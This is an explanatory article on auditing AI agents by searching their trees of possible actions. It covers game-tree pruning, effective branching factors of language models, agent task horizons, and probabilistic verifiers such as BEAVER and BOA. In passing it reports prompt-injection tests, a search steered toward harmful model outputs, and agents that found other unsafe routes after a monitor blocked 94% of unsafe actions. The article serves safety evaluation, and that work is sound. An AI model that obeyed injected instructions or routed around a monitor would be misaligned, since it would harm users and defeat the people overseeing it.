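Treating the agent as hostile removes the auditor's last opportunity to prune. Cutoffs require two players with opposite aims, so that a good move for one makes some of the other's options irrelevant. A hostile agent and a hostile environment have the same aim, an unsafe outcome, so together they amount to one player with 200 moves per round who needs to find only one unsafe leaf.

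Removing permissions helps much more. If the office agent had 3 permitted actions instead of 40, the tree would have 15^10 trajectories, about 5.8 × 10^11. A computer that labels a million per second could check them all in a week.

### How probable is an unsafe trajectory?

Suppose one office agent leaks the salary file in half its runs and another leaks it once in a billion runs. Minimax gives both the same value, unsafe, because each has at least one trajectory that ends in a leak. Most people would still be more willing to deploy the second agent.

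*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers whether the probability of a failure within k steps is at most some threshold from every possible starting state. Answering this requires the probability of each action and response. In one of Gross and Spieker's environments, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles. Its trained policy had a 0.84 probability of colliding within the time limit. The calculation that left the policy open gave a probability of 1, which is only an upper bound on what some policy might do.

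Alpha-beta cutoffs do not carry over to calculating an agent's probability of failure. When a program takes a minimum, one low score can make all the higher ones irrelevant, but the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all unsafe trajectories. An auditor who leaves out a branch can therefore underestimate the total by as much as the probability of that branch.

### Why a safe tree takes the longest to search

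An AND node is safe only if all its branches are safe, so the auditor can stop checking it after finding one unsafe branch. If the whole tree is safe, the auditor never finds one and has to check every branch of each AND node it evaluates.

Proof-number search, which Schaeffer's team used for checkers, measures this difference. Each node is true, false or still unknown, as *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) explains, and the program keeps expanding the tree where settling the root seems likely to take the least work. For each node, it tracks the fewest leaves that would prove the claim (the proof number) and the fewest that would disprove it (the disproof number). According to *On Computation Complexity of True Proof Number Search* (2021), an AND node's proof number is the sum of its branches' proof numbers, and its disproof number is the smallest of their disproof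 numbers. At an OR node, the rules are reversed.

When the fixed office agent's tree is fully expanded but no trajectory has been judged, the root has a proof number of 9,765,625 and a disproof number of 1. Each safe trajectory reduces the proof number by one and leaves the disproof number unchanged. After 9,765,624 safe results, both numbers are 1, and the last trajectory will either prove that the agent is safe or disprove it.

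The search can end much sooner if the tree is unsafe. If one trajectory in 10,000 is unsafe, an auditor who checks them in random order will need about 10,000 checks on average to find one. If there is only one unsafe trajectory in the tree, the average is 4.9 million. Checking suspicious trajectories first can shorten the search. But if the agent is safe, the order makes no difference, because the auditor has to check every trajectory. In chess, by contrast, good move ordering also makes proofs smaller.

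### Which branches an auditor may skip

An auditor can skip a branch without weakening the certificate if they can prove a claim that covers every trajectory in it. The simplest case is a subtree they have already proved safe. Suppose the fixed office agent stops working whenever the server denies it access, and stopping is harmless. In each round, one of the five responses then ends the task, and the number of trajectories falls from 9.8 million to 1.4 million.

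The auditor can also skip everything below an unsafe event that no later step can undo. If the agent leaks the salary file in round 3, all 78,125 possible continuations over the remaining seven rounds are unsafe. This helps most in the search for a safe policy, where the auditor has to reject bad actions. If each of the 40 possible first actions could cause an immediate leak, 40 checks would prove that no safe policy exists, instead of the 10^16 in the table. This kind of pruning saves no checks in a tree without violations.

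When harm comes in degrees, a proved limit on the total harm can justify pruning a branch. Suppose "unsafe" means losing more than $1,000, the agent can make one payment per round, and the bank rejects any payment above $100. If the agent has lost $200 with five rounds left, it can lose at most $700 in total. The auditor can skip all 3,125 continuations, provided the bank enforces the limit and payments are the only way to lose money.

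Skipping a branch because it looks harmless is different, and resembles forward pruning, in which early game programs often searched only the moves that seemed important. Plaat (2026) reports in *Learning to Play* that these rules missed too many tactics, and that chess and checkers programmers went back to searching every legal move once their computers were fast enough. One later rule, the null-move heuristic, still works well in chess. The program lets a player skip a turn, and if the player's position remains strong enough for a cutoff, it doesn't search the real moves. This fails when every legal move makes the position worse, because skipping a turn is then an advantage that the rules don't allow.

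For an agent, danger often comes from a combination of steps, as in the salary file leak. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can pass a check at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up, yet most of the tools they compare check one step at a time. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

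Guesses can still be useful if the auditor checks them later. In its checkers proof, the University of Alberta team first treated positions with very high or low estimates as likely wins or losses and built a provisional proof on them. It then replaced these estimates with proofs, which took the vast majority of the search effort. Human experts would have considered many of these positions decided, but the estimates were occasionally wrong. If an auditor stops at the provisional stage, the certificate has to count the branches judged probably safe as unchecked.

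### Is the audit a game against an opponent?

The game model fits the environment well when someone is trying to make the agent fail. The office agent reads e-mails and web pages that strangers can write. If all five responses were equally likely in each round, a particular sequence of ten would occur about once in 9.8 million runs, or once in five years at 5,000 tasks a day. An attacker who controls the responses can produce that sequence on the first try. A proof that covers every response would still hold against such an attacker, but averages over ordinary use would be very misleading. Schmalz and Jain likewise treat action outcomes as the moves of an adversary who wins by reaching a failure. With this approach, the auditor also doesn't have to estimate how likely each response is.

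The model fits the agent badly. Max avoids B because A is better, but an agent has no such reason to avoid an unsafe action. It follows a policy that its training or instructions fixed before the audit began. An auditor who discards an action because a safer one was available is assuming that the agent will choose the safer one, which is what the audit was supposed to prove.

A designer can make that assumption true by restricting the agent. If a program blocks every action outside the safe policy that the search found, checking the 9.8 million leaves proves that the restricted agent is safe, as long as the tree includes every response the environment can give. Marzari and colleagues report that systems that block unsafe actions at run time can provide such guarantees, but that researchers have demonstrated them mainly in small environments with a limited set of discrete states and actions.

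## How large is the action tree of a language-model agent?

The example assumes that the office agent has 40 actions. A real agent writes text, and the size of its tree depends on whether an auditor counts each word, each tool call or each change to the company's files as a step. At most points in a text, a trained model has little more than one likely way to continue, but an agent writes so much text that even this slight branching produces far more trajectories than anyone could check.

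### Tokens, tool calls and changes in the world

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of open models that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. This seems to give a fixed branching factor, with 128,000^N possible sequences of N tokens. A 30-token tool call would then have about 10^153 possible versions, compared with 10^115 trajectories in the office agent's entire 50-round tree.

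Nearly all of those versions are gibberish. Many systems discard improbable tokens before drawing the next one, and how many remain varies by position. There may be only one after "The capital of France is" but dozens at the start of an e-mail.

Counting tool calls excludes the gibberish, but a call includes arguments, the details that the agent fills in. If the company has 2,000 documents and 500 addresses, the tool "send a document" allows a million different calls. The number of possible calls also changes during the task. A search that returns 12 new files gives the agent 12 more files it can open. If an argument is free text, such as the body of an e-mail, only a limit on its length keeps the number of calls finite.

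An auditor can also count changes in the world. Searching a mailbox changes nothing, so it doesn't count as a step, while a single command that deletes 300 files makes 300 changes. This count is closest to what the auditor cares about, since most harm involves some change outside the agent. But the auditor then has to treat what the agent has read as part of the state of the world, or the tree will omit the first half of the salary leak.

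Many token sequences can amount to the same action. Suppose an e-mail has ten places where the agent could use either of two synonyms, and the mail tool accepts its three arguments in any order. The same action can then be written as 2^10 × 6 = 6,144 different texts, not counting any reasoning the model writes first. The probability of the action is the sum of the probabilities of all these texts. If the agent sends this e-mail in half its runs and all the texts are equally likely, each text has a probability of about one in 12,000. An auditor who looks at single texts would see thousands of rare events instead of one common action. Nearly identical texts can also be different actions, since changing one token in the address can turn a harmless e-mail into a leak.

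### The effective branching factor

The vocabulary counts every token equally, however improbable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured instead how many tokens a model is effectively choosing among. Their measure, the effective branching factor B, is based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For one choice among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

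H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If there are k equally likely options, the entropy H is ln k, so exp(H) equals k. If there are two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, exp(H) is about 1.38 instead of 2, because the choice is less uncertain than one between two equally likely options.

For a text of N tokens, one adds up the average entropy of each token given the ones before it. Calling this total H_N, exp(H_N) is the number of equally likely texts that would be just as uncertain as the model's actual output. Yang and colleagues treat this number as the size of the effective tree. They then ask how wide an even tree with N levels would have to be to have that many leaves:

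B^N = exp(H_N), and therefore B = exp(H_N / N).

Because B is an average, trees of different shapes can have the same B. In one of the paper's examples, a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and then between two more. In the other, it chooses among four tokens at the first position and has no choice at the second. Both trees have four leaves and a B of 2, but an auditor of the second tree could find every branch by examining the first token.

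Nobody can add up the entropy over every possible text, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs for each prompt. For short outputs, they computed the entropy at every position. For long ones, they averaged −ln p over the sampled tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, and proved that this average approaches the average entropy as the text grows. The estimates are somewhat low because a small sample misses rare, high-entropy stretches of text. In one check, the estimate kept rising as the number of samples went from 4 to 64.

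### How wide the tree is in practice

The main experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3, each in a base version trained only to predict text and an aligned version trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The models answered exam questions, wrote news articles and stories, wrote texts that had to avoid certain words, and continued strings of random tokens.

Alignment training reduced B by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and by up to a factor of ten at the first few tokens, from about 12 to about 1.2. Yang and colleagues suspect that the training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even a base model would be predictable. To test this, they used a small aligned model to supply single words whenever a large base model had no clearly likely next word. The base model's B fell quickly, and most of the supplied words came early in the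 text.

The reduction depends on the model and the task. OLMo 2, another open family, narrowed less than Llama. In a separate series of models that wrote stories, B fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example answers, and to 2.17 after further training on human preferences. An agent that drafts reports may therefore have a much wider tree than one that does arithmetic.

On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, all the widths were close to 1. The table gives these measurements and, in the last column, the size of the effective tree if the same width held for 1,000 tokens:

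| Model | Type | B | B^1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Trained to reason at length | 1.23 | about 10^90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trained to reason at length | 1.23 | about 10^90 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Aligned | 1.28 | about 10^107 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aligned | 1.31 | about 10^117 |
| Llama-3-70B | Base | 1.31 | about 10^117 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 1.35 | about 10^130 |

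The gap between base and aligned models is smaller here partly because this test used a lower temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Even so, the difference between widths of 1.23 and 1.35 becomes a factor of 10^40 in tree size over 1,000 tokens. Length matters just as much. The reasoning models have the lowest widths but also write the longest answers, and a model with a width of 1.23 loses its advantage over one with a width of 1.28 if its answers are 19% longer.

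These models came out between 2023 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for the larger models that run agents today. Comparisons across model families are also unreliable because each family divides text into tokens in its own way. If one model needs 500 tokens for a text that takes another 1,000, the same total uncertainty gives a B of 1.56 instead of 1.25. (The paper states that longer tokens tend to lower B, but if the total uncertainty is fixed, they raise it.)

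### What unexpected feedback does

B usually falls as a text goes on, because the words already written limit what can sensibly follow. But it also fell when the prompt was a meaningless random string, so Yang and colleagues tried replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones. B jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued from its own words. They conclude that models tend to become more predictable as they read more of their own text, and that unexpected outside text can temporarily reverse this.

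An agent reads outside text in every round, and the same paper includes a small test of how such text affects B. The test used four situations: a chess endgame, a warehouse robot, a programmer's debugging session and a rescue drone. Each prompt gave the model a task, the current state and a partial plan, followed by one message from the environment. In the warehouse, for example, the message reported either that the robot had reached the corridor as planned or that a cart was blocking it and the grip on the package was unstable. Bad news and random characters both raised B compared with the message that all was well. The effect was largest in the less strongly aligned models and sometimes close to zero in the most strongly aligned ones.

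The test covered a single message, so it can't show how B changes over 50 rounds. It does suggest that an auditor should not measure the width only on smooth runs. A missing file or a strange e-mail may widen the tree in the runs where the agent is most likely to do something unplanned.

### From tokens to trajectories

Suppose an agent has a B of 1.25, which is within the range in the table, and writes 1,000 tokens. Its effective tree has 1.25^1000 sequences, or about 10^97. A typical sequence has a probability of around 10^-97, so the agent will almost certainly never write the same 1,000 tokens twice.

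Many of these sequences differ only in wording, so an auditor who could group them by meaning would have fewer to check. Yang and colleagues' measure cannot group them because it treats two phrasings of the same sentence as different outputs. They point to an existing alternative, semantic entropy, which groups sampled outputs by meaning and then measures the uncertainty over the groups.

Grouping would still leave a large tree. If the agent has only two real choices at each of 100 steps, such as whether to ask for confirmation or go ahead, there are 2^100 trajectories, or about 10^30. The office agent's permissions allow 40^100 action sequences over the same number of steps, or about 10^160, so knowing the agent's habits shrinks the tree enormously. But an exhaustive search of the smaller tree would still take 4 × 10^16 years on a computer that labels a million trajectories per second.

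B can also be low when the agent makes a real choice at every step. Suppose each tool call has 50 tokens, and the model is certain of all but one, which decides between two equally likely recipients. Averaged over the call, B is 2^(1/50), or about 1.014. An auditor might conclude that the agent is almost deterministic, even though each recipient has a 50% chance of being chosen. Auditors therefore learn more from the width at the tokens that determine the action than from the average over all tokens.

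### What a width near 1 can hide

The effective branching factor, B, describes where most of the probability lies, and an unsafe branch may lie elsewhere. Yang and colleagues discuss a model that picks one token with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, where the second token leads to a completely different text. B is then about 1.06.

Suppose an agent faces such a choice at each of 100 steps, and the rare option is always to skip a safety check. The effective tree has only about 270 sequences, yet the agent skips at least one check in 63% of runs, because the probability of never skipping one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The figure of 270 correctly measures uncertainty, but a list of the 270 most likely trajectories would not cover all the ways the agent can fail.

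Much rarer branches barely affect B. An option with a probability of one in a million raises the width at its step from 1 to about 1.000015. But if the office agent handles 5,000 tasks a day and faces this choice 50 times in each, it will take the rare option about once every four days.

The usual way of measuring B can remove such branches altogether. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens at each position, up to a combined probability of 90%, and rescaled the rest of the calculation to match. If the most likely token has a probability of 92%, only that token is kept, and the width at that position is exactly 1. An agent that samples without this cutoff would choose a different token there 8% of the time. The auditor therefore has to measure B with the deployed agent's sampling settings.

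### How long do agents run?

The size of the tree also depends on its depth, and agents' tasks are getting longer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026) described agents that work independently for minutes or hours while they call tools and revise their approach. Counts of steps are harder to find. Dantas and colleagues' review put the limit for verified systems at 5 to 30 actions and contrasted this with plans of 50 to 500 or more. With two real choices per action, 50 actions give about 10^15 trajectories and 500 give about 10^150.

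The best-known measurements use hours of human work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

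METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

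A time horizon doesn't give the depth of the tree, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons measure task difficulty, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program all at once where a person would build it in stages. A week of human work could therefore take an agent 100 actions or several thousand, so an auditor has to count them in the agent's logs.

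Everyday work also looks different from METR's tests. OpenAI found in November that its internal agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, published in September, reports that over the previous six months, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention is another response from the environment that the auditor can hardly list in advance.

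Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks agents can handle in practice. For a success rate of 80%, Naam compares a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September 2026 with data from inside OpenAI and Google, which give about 12 and 9 minutes (133 and 177 times shorter). But these figures measure how much work an agent can complete reliably, and an agent that fails may still have taken hundreds of actions. An auditor has to include those failed runs because an agent can do harm without finishing its task.

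If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the task, doubling the length doubles the tree's depth and squares the number of trajectories. An agent with 10^30 trajectories today would have 10^60 after one doubling, which takes 3.6 months at the rate Faisal reports. Agents may keep finding ways to do the same work in fewer steps, which would slow this growth.

Some users also run several agents at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that a growing number of OpenAI's researchers work with four or more agents at the same time. Suppose four agents share a set of files and each carries out a fixed sequence of 50 actions. Even though the agents make no choices, their actions can interleave in 200!/(50!)^4 ways, or about 10^117. Most of these orders will probably lead to the same result, but in some, one agent may send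 a file just after another has pasted the salaries into it.

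## Can an auditor search only the likely branches?

An auditor can prove a bound on p, the probability of an unsafe run, by searching only the likely branches of the tree, because the total probability of the unsearched branches is known. For responses of a few dozen tokens, this total is often small enough for the bound to be useful. In a run of several thousand tokens, almost all the probability belongs to trajectories that are each too unlikely to examine, so the bound is nearly useless.

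### Searching in order of probability

The search needs the model's next-token probabilities. Running the model once on a text, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every token that could come next. The verifier in *BEAVER*, by Nalin Wadhwa and colleagues, uses these probabilities to decide where to search. Developers can get them for their own models, and anyone can compute them for an open model, but customers who can only send prompts to a company's server usually can't.

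The verifier builds a tree of tokens and keeps a list of its leaves, called the frontier. At each step it picks the most probable leaf that is still unresolved. If the leaf is a complete response, the judge labels it safe or unsafe. If it is unfinished, one forward pass adds a branch for every possible next token, and these branches split the leaf's probability. The search stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above the tolerance, ε.

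The probabilities of the leaves always add up to 1. If the safe leaves have a total probability s and the unsafe ones a total u, then

u ≤ p ≤ 1 − s.

The width of this interval, 1 − s − u, is the unresolved mass. Expanding a leaf doesn't change either bound, and labelling a leaf narrows the interval, so the auditor can stop at any point with a valid result.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks a model for a command that lists the files in a folder, including hidden ones. The judge labels a command unsafe if it contains `rm`, which deletes files, `chmod`, which changes who may use them, or the path of the file that lists the system's users. The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` and `cat` 0.05 each, and an empty response 0.03. With ε set at 0.08, the search goes as follows:

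| Latest result | Forward passes so far | Safe (s) | Unsafe (u) | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `ls -la` is safe | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| `ls` is safe | 3 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.52 |
| `echo ~` is safe | 7 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |
| `rm -rf /home` is unsafe | 8 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The search then stops because each of the eight unresolved leaves has a probability of at most 0.06. The search has proved that p lies between 0.09 and 0.42.

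The judge can also label unfinished sequences if no later token can undo a violation. In this example, it could label `rm` and `chmod` unsafe as soon as they appear. That would save three forward passes and raise the lower bound from 0.09 to 0.17.

### Why the cost is no longer exponential

The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, but few of them can be likely. Two different sequences of the same length can't both occur in one run, so the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to at most 1. Fewer than 1/ε of them can therefore have a probability above ε. If responses have at most N tokens, the search has to consider unfinished sequences of N different lengths, from 0 to N − 1. It therefore expands fewer than

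N/ε

sequences in total. For 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, that is fewer than 32,000 forward passes, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^163 responses.

Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of search reaches a given tolerance ε in fewer forward passes. Any verifier has to expand every unfinished sequence whose probability is above ε, because any sequence it skipped would stay unresolved. A sequence is never more probable than its own beginning, so a search that always expands the most probable leaf gets through all of these sequences before any less probable one, and then stops without having made any unnecessary expansions.

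The theorem doesn't guarantee that this order settles the most cases on a fixed budget. On one model's coding prompts, a rule that favoured branches near earlier violations settled whether the prompt was acceptable in 178 of 300 cases, compared with 157 for the most-probable-first rule, but it used 30% more forward passes.

The N/ε limit does not guarantee a useful bound either. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every position and always writes 20 tokens. After ten tokens, every sequence has a probability of 1/1,024, which is just below a tolerance of 0.001. The search therefore stops after 1,023 forward passes. It has not completed any responses by then, so it can only bound p between 0 and 1.

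### Results on short responses

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, the models completed e-mail addresses, and the judge checked for real ones from a leaked collection. In the second, they continued C and C++ code from just before a line where the original was insecure. In the third, they finished sentences chosen to provoke toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions that pushed the model to misbehave, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The tolerance was 0.01 for e-mail addresses and 0.001 for the other two tasks.

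They called a prompt "safe" if at least 90% of the probability satisfied the judge, and "risky" otherwise. This is a lenient standard. An office agent that only just met it could fail on 500 of its 5,000 tasks a day. When the bounds lay on both sides of 90%, the prompt remained undecided. Each row of the table covers 1,500 combinations of a prompt and a model:

| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with the sampling verifier |
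|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 (6%) | 96 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 (46%) | 889 |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 (21%) | 1,172 |

The last column shows results for a sampling verifier, which draws complete responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky on toxic text and 1.2 times as many on code. On e-mail addresses the two were about equal, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many forward passes. Drawing the same response again adds nothing to the sampling verifier's total, and it computes every token of every draw, while BEAVER computes a beginning shared by several responses only once.

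People who sample a model's responses usually just count the unsafe ones. This would have settled many of the toxic prompts with little computation, at a small risk of error. Suppose 10 of 20 random responses are toxic. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing that many would be below one in 100,000. Twenty responses of up to 32 tokens take at most 640 forward passes, and BEAVER used an average of 595 per toxicity prompt on Gemma-3-12B, one of the five models. The factor of 7.6 therefore measures an advantage over another way of computing exact bounds and is not evidence against ordinary sampling.

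BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the two longer tasks. Much greater precision would require far more computation. For the smallest model on toxic text, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 50 times as many forward passes but reduced the average unresolved mass only from 0.27 to 0.18. If each further tenfold cut in the tolerance continued to remove a fifth of the unresolved mass and require seven times as many forward passes, reducing that mass to 0.01 would take more than 10^14 forward passes per prompt.

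Changing how the model picks its tokens helps far more. The main tests used the model's raw probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested the smallest model with typical sampling settings, which favour the likelier tokens. The number of undecided coding prompts fell from 144 to 9 out of 300, and the search needed about a quarter as many forward passes. With greedy output, no prompt was undecided and the search needed 27 passes on average. An auditor should therefore search the tree under the settings the agent will use.

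### Bounds from one side

The search by Nazeri and colleagues, described earlier, gives only a lower bound on p. To steer it towards harmful answers, they took 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each text. They averaged the activations for each set, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with harm. The search expands the sequence with the highest score, which combines the sequence's probability with how closely its activations match that direction.

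The bound holds even if the steering is poor, because the search adds up the exact probabilities of responses that the judge has labelled harmful. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer of these responses and the bound is lower. In one experiment, the search found a token that led the model into harmful answers but was so unlikely that random sampling would almost never have produced it.

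The bounds can be extremely small. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the search proved a lower bound on p of about 2 × 10^-14 at one setting and 4 × 10^-34 at another. The true value may be much higher, but if p were 2 × 10^-14, a billion runs a day would produce a harmful response less than once a century on average.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task with two models. Their version certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in all four comparisons (for example, 20 versus 47 on toxic text with Gemma-3-12B) and could not certify any as safe. But the test suited BEAVER, because certifying a prompt as risky required its unsafe responses to have a total probability above 10%, and a search designed to find rare failures has no advantage when failures are that common.

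### How the unresolved mass grows with length

The search stays within the N/ε limit by skipping unlikely sequences, and in a long run every sequence is unlikely. A typical sequence of N tokens has a probability of roughly B^-N, where B is the effective branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured. At a B of 1.25, this probability falls below 10^-3 after about 31 tokens and below 10^-6 after about 62. To keep typical sequences in the search, an auditor has to lower the tolerance a thousandfold for every 31 additional tokens, about the length of one short tool call, and each reduction can require about a thousand times as many forward passes.

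Some sequences are much more probable than the typical one, so the unresolved mass grows gradually. Suppose an agent makes a series of independent choices, each between a usual option with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. A run with n choices, k of them rare, has a probability of

0.9^(n−k) × 0.1^k.

With 20 choices and a tolerance of 10^-3, the search can resolve runs with up to two rare choices, since each has a probability of at least 0.0015. Runs with three rare choices have a probability of 0.00017 each and remain unresolved. Two or fewer rare choices occur in 68% of runs, so 32% of the probability is unresolved. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

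| Choices in the run | Unresolved at ε = 10^-3 | Unresolved at ε = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 0.015% |
| 20 | 32% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 82% | 18% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.97% |

At 50 choices and a tolerance of 10^-3, the search can resolve only the run in which the agent always takes the usual option. An ordinary test would already cover this greedy run.

Differences in wording add to the problem. In the earlier example of an e-mail with 6,144 equally likely versions, the agent sent the e-mail in half its runs, but each version had a probability of about one in 12,000. A search with a tolerance of 10^-3 would not resolve any of them, so this one common action would leave half the probability open. If every version began with the recipient's address and the address alone made the e-mail a leak, the judge could label it before the wording varied. The judge could not label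 a safe e-mail that early, because it has to wait until nothing unsafe can follow.

Wadhwa and colleagues saw this effect in models that write out their reasoning before answering. On toxic prompts, one model decided to refuse in 301 sampled chains of reasoning, but the search could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe. A refusal can continue in many ways, and most versions fell below the tolerance.

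### A threshold that falls with length

Lin and colleagues published an extension of this kind of search to agents in May 2026. Their system, BOA, uses a threshold that falls as the trajectory gets longer:

τ(n) = ε × Lₙ.

Here Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens the agent writes, over runs of at least n tokens. A trajectory of n tokens is "in budget" if its probability is at least τ(n). In a perfectly even tree with a width of 1.25, every sequence of n tokens has probability 1.25^-n. Lₙ therefore has the same value, and every trajectory is in budget, whatever its length.

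With the lower threshold, the computation needed for a full search again grows exponentially with sequence length. At most 1/τ(n) sequences of length n can be in budget, and this limit now grows with n. The even tree has about 10^97 trajectories of 1,000 tokens, all in budget. BOA therefore explores only part of the in-budget set.

Within one agent turn, BOA builds a tree whose branches are chunks of four tokens, with up to ten chunks sampled from the model at each node. It uses chunks because calling the judge after every token would use up the available time before the agent had finished a single tool call. The search first tries many different beginnings, then concentrates on those that look most likely to become unsafe. When a turn ends in a tool call, a simulated environment executes it, and the result starts a new tree for the next turn. BOA continues from a sample of the possible turns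 and drops those with too little probability.

The result is a safety score, S, which Lin and colleagues define as

S = probability of the safe in-budget trajectories / probability of all in-budget trajectories.

To estimate it, BOA works backwards from the leaves. The judge scores each completed trajectory. If the search runs out of budget at an unfinished leaf, BOA samples several random continuations from the agent and averages their scores. It then scores each inner node by averaging the scores of its branches, weighted by their probabilities.

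Lin and colleagues ran BOA on 72 prompts from a benchmark for agent safety, using four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and a limit of ten minutes per prompt. Their selection rule, six prompts from each of eight risk categories, would give 48 prompts, not 72. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 70B had the highest mean scores, 0.53 and 0.52. On prompts where greedy runs of the four models had disagreed, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1 8B only 0.18. The team deliberately included some prompts on which all four models had failed, so these scores are weak evidence about everyday tasks.

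They also tested defences against prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions meant to take over the agent. On seven such cases, Llama-3.1 8B's mean score was 0.40 with no defence, 0.83 when the model was told not to obey outside text, and 0.33 with a more general safety instruction. Qwen2.5 32B scored 1.00 with either defence, but that would prove every in-budget trajectory safe only if the search had examined them all.

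The average number of tokens generated per prompt ranged from 1,100 for Llama-3.1 70B to 92,900 for Llama-3.1 8B, which made many invalid tool calls and had to retry them. The average time per prompt was between two and six minutes. To decide where to search next, BOA generates five continuations of up to 100 tokens for each node. Full-length continuations would use 500 tokens per node, so 1,100 tokens would cover only two nodes. The search on Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model, must therefore have been very shallow or used very short continuations.

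### What the safety score leaves out

The score says nothing about trajectories outside the budget. If the in-budget trajectories have a total probability m, then a score of S proves only that

(1 − S)m ≤ p ≤ 1 − Sm.

Even a perfect score of 1 allows p to be as high as 1 − m, and Lin and colleagues do not report m.

The share of runs that meet the threshold can be small when runs are long, even though the threshold falls with length. Suppose the agent that chooses between options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 makes 100 choices. The average probability of the option it picks is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so L₁₀₀ is 0.82^100, or about 2.4 × 10^-9. With ε at 10^-3, the threshold is 2.4 × 10^-12. A run with ten rare choices, the average number, has a probability of about 7.6 × 10^-15, roughly 300 times below the threshold. Only runs with at most seven rare choices meet the threshold, and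 the agent produces these 21% of the time.

A few very probable runs pull up the average Lₙ, and this effect grows as runs get longer. If the rare option is to skip a safety check, the search excludes exactly the runs in which the agent skips the most checks. An auditor could lower ε to include them, but would then have even more runs to search.

The published scores may also not be probabilities. The definition weights each trajectory by its probability, but Lin and colleagues describe the score in their experiments as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe. BOA deliberately looks for unsafe trajectories, so an unweighted fraction would probably make an agent seem more dangerous than it is.

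BOA uses a language model as its judge, and the search can magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gives some harmless sequences a low safety score, a search that favours low scores will keep returning to them. Lin and colleagues removed prompts whose greedy outputs the judge could not label reliably, but this filter did not cover the other outputs that the search produced for the remaining prompts. BOA also counts invalid tool calls as safe without running the judge, which can raise the scores of less capable models.

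Because BOA treats the environment as deterministic, it would follow only one of the five responses the office agent could receive in each round. If the agent leaks the salary file only after a connection times out, a search in which the connection always works will miss the leak.

### Search or sampling?

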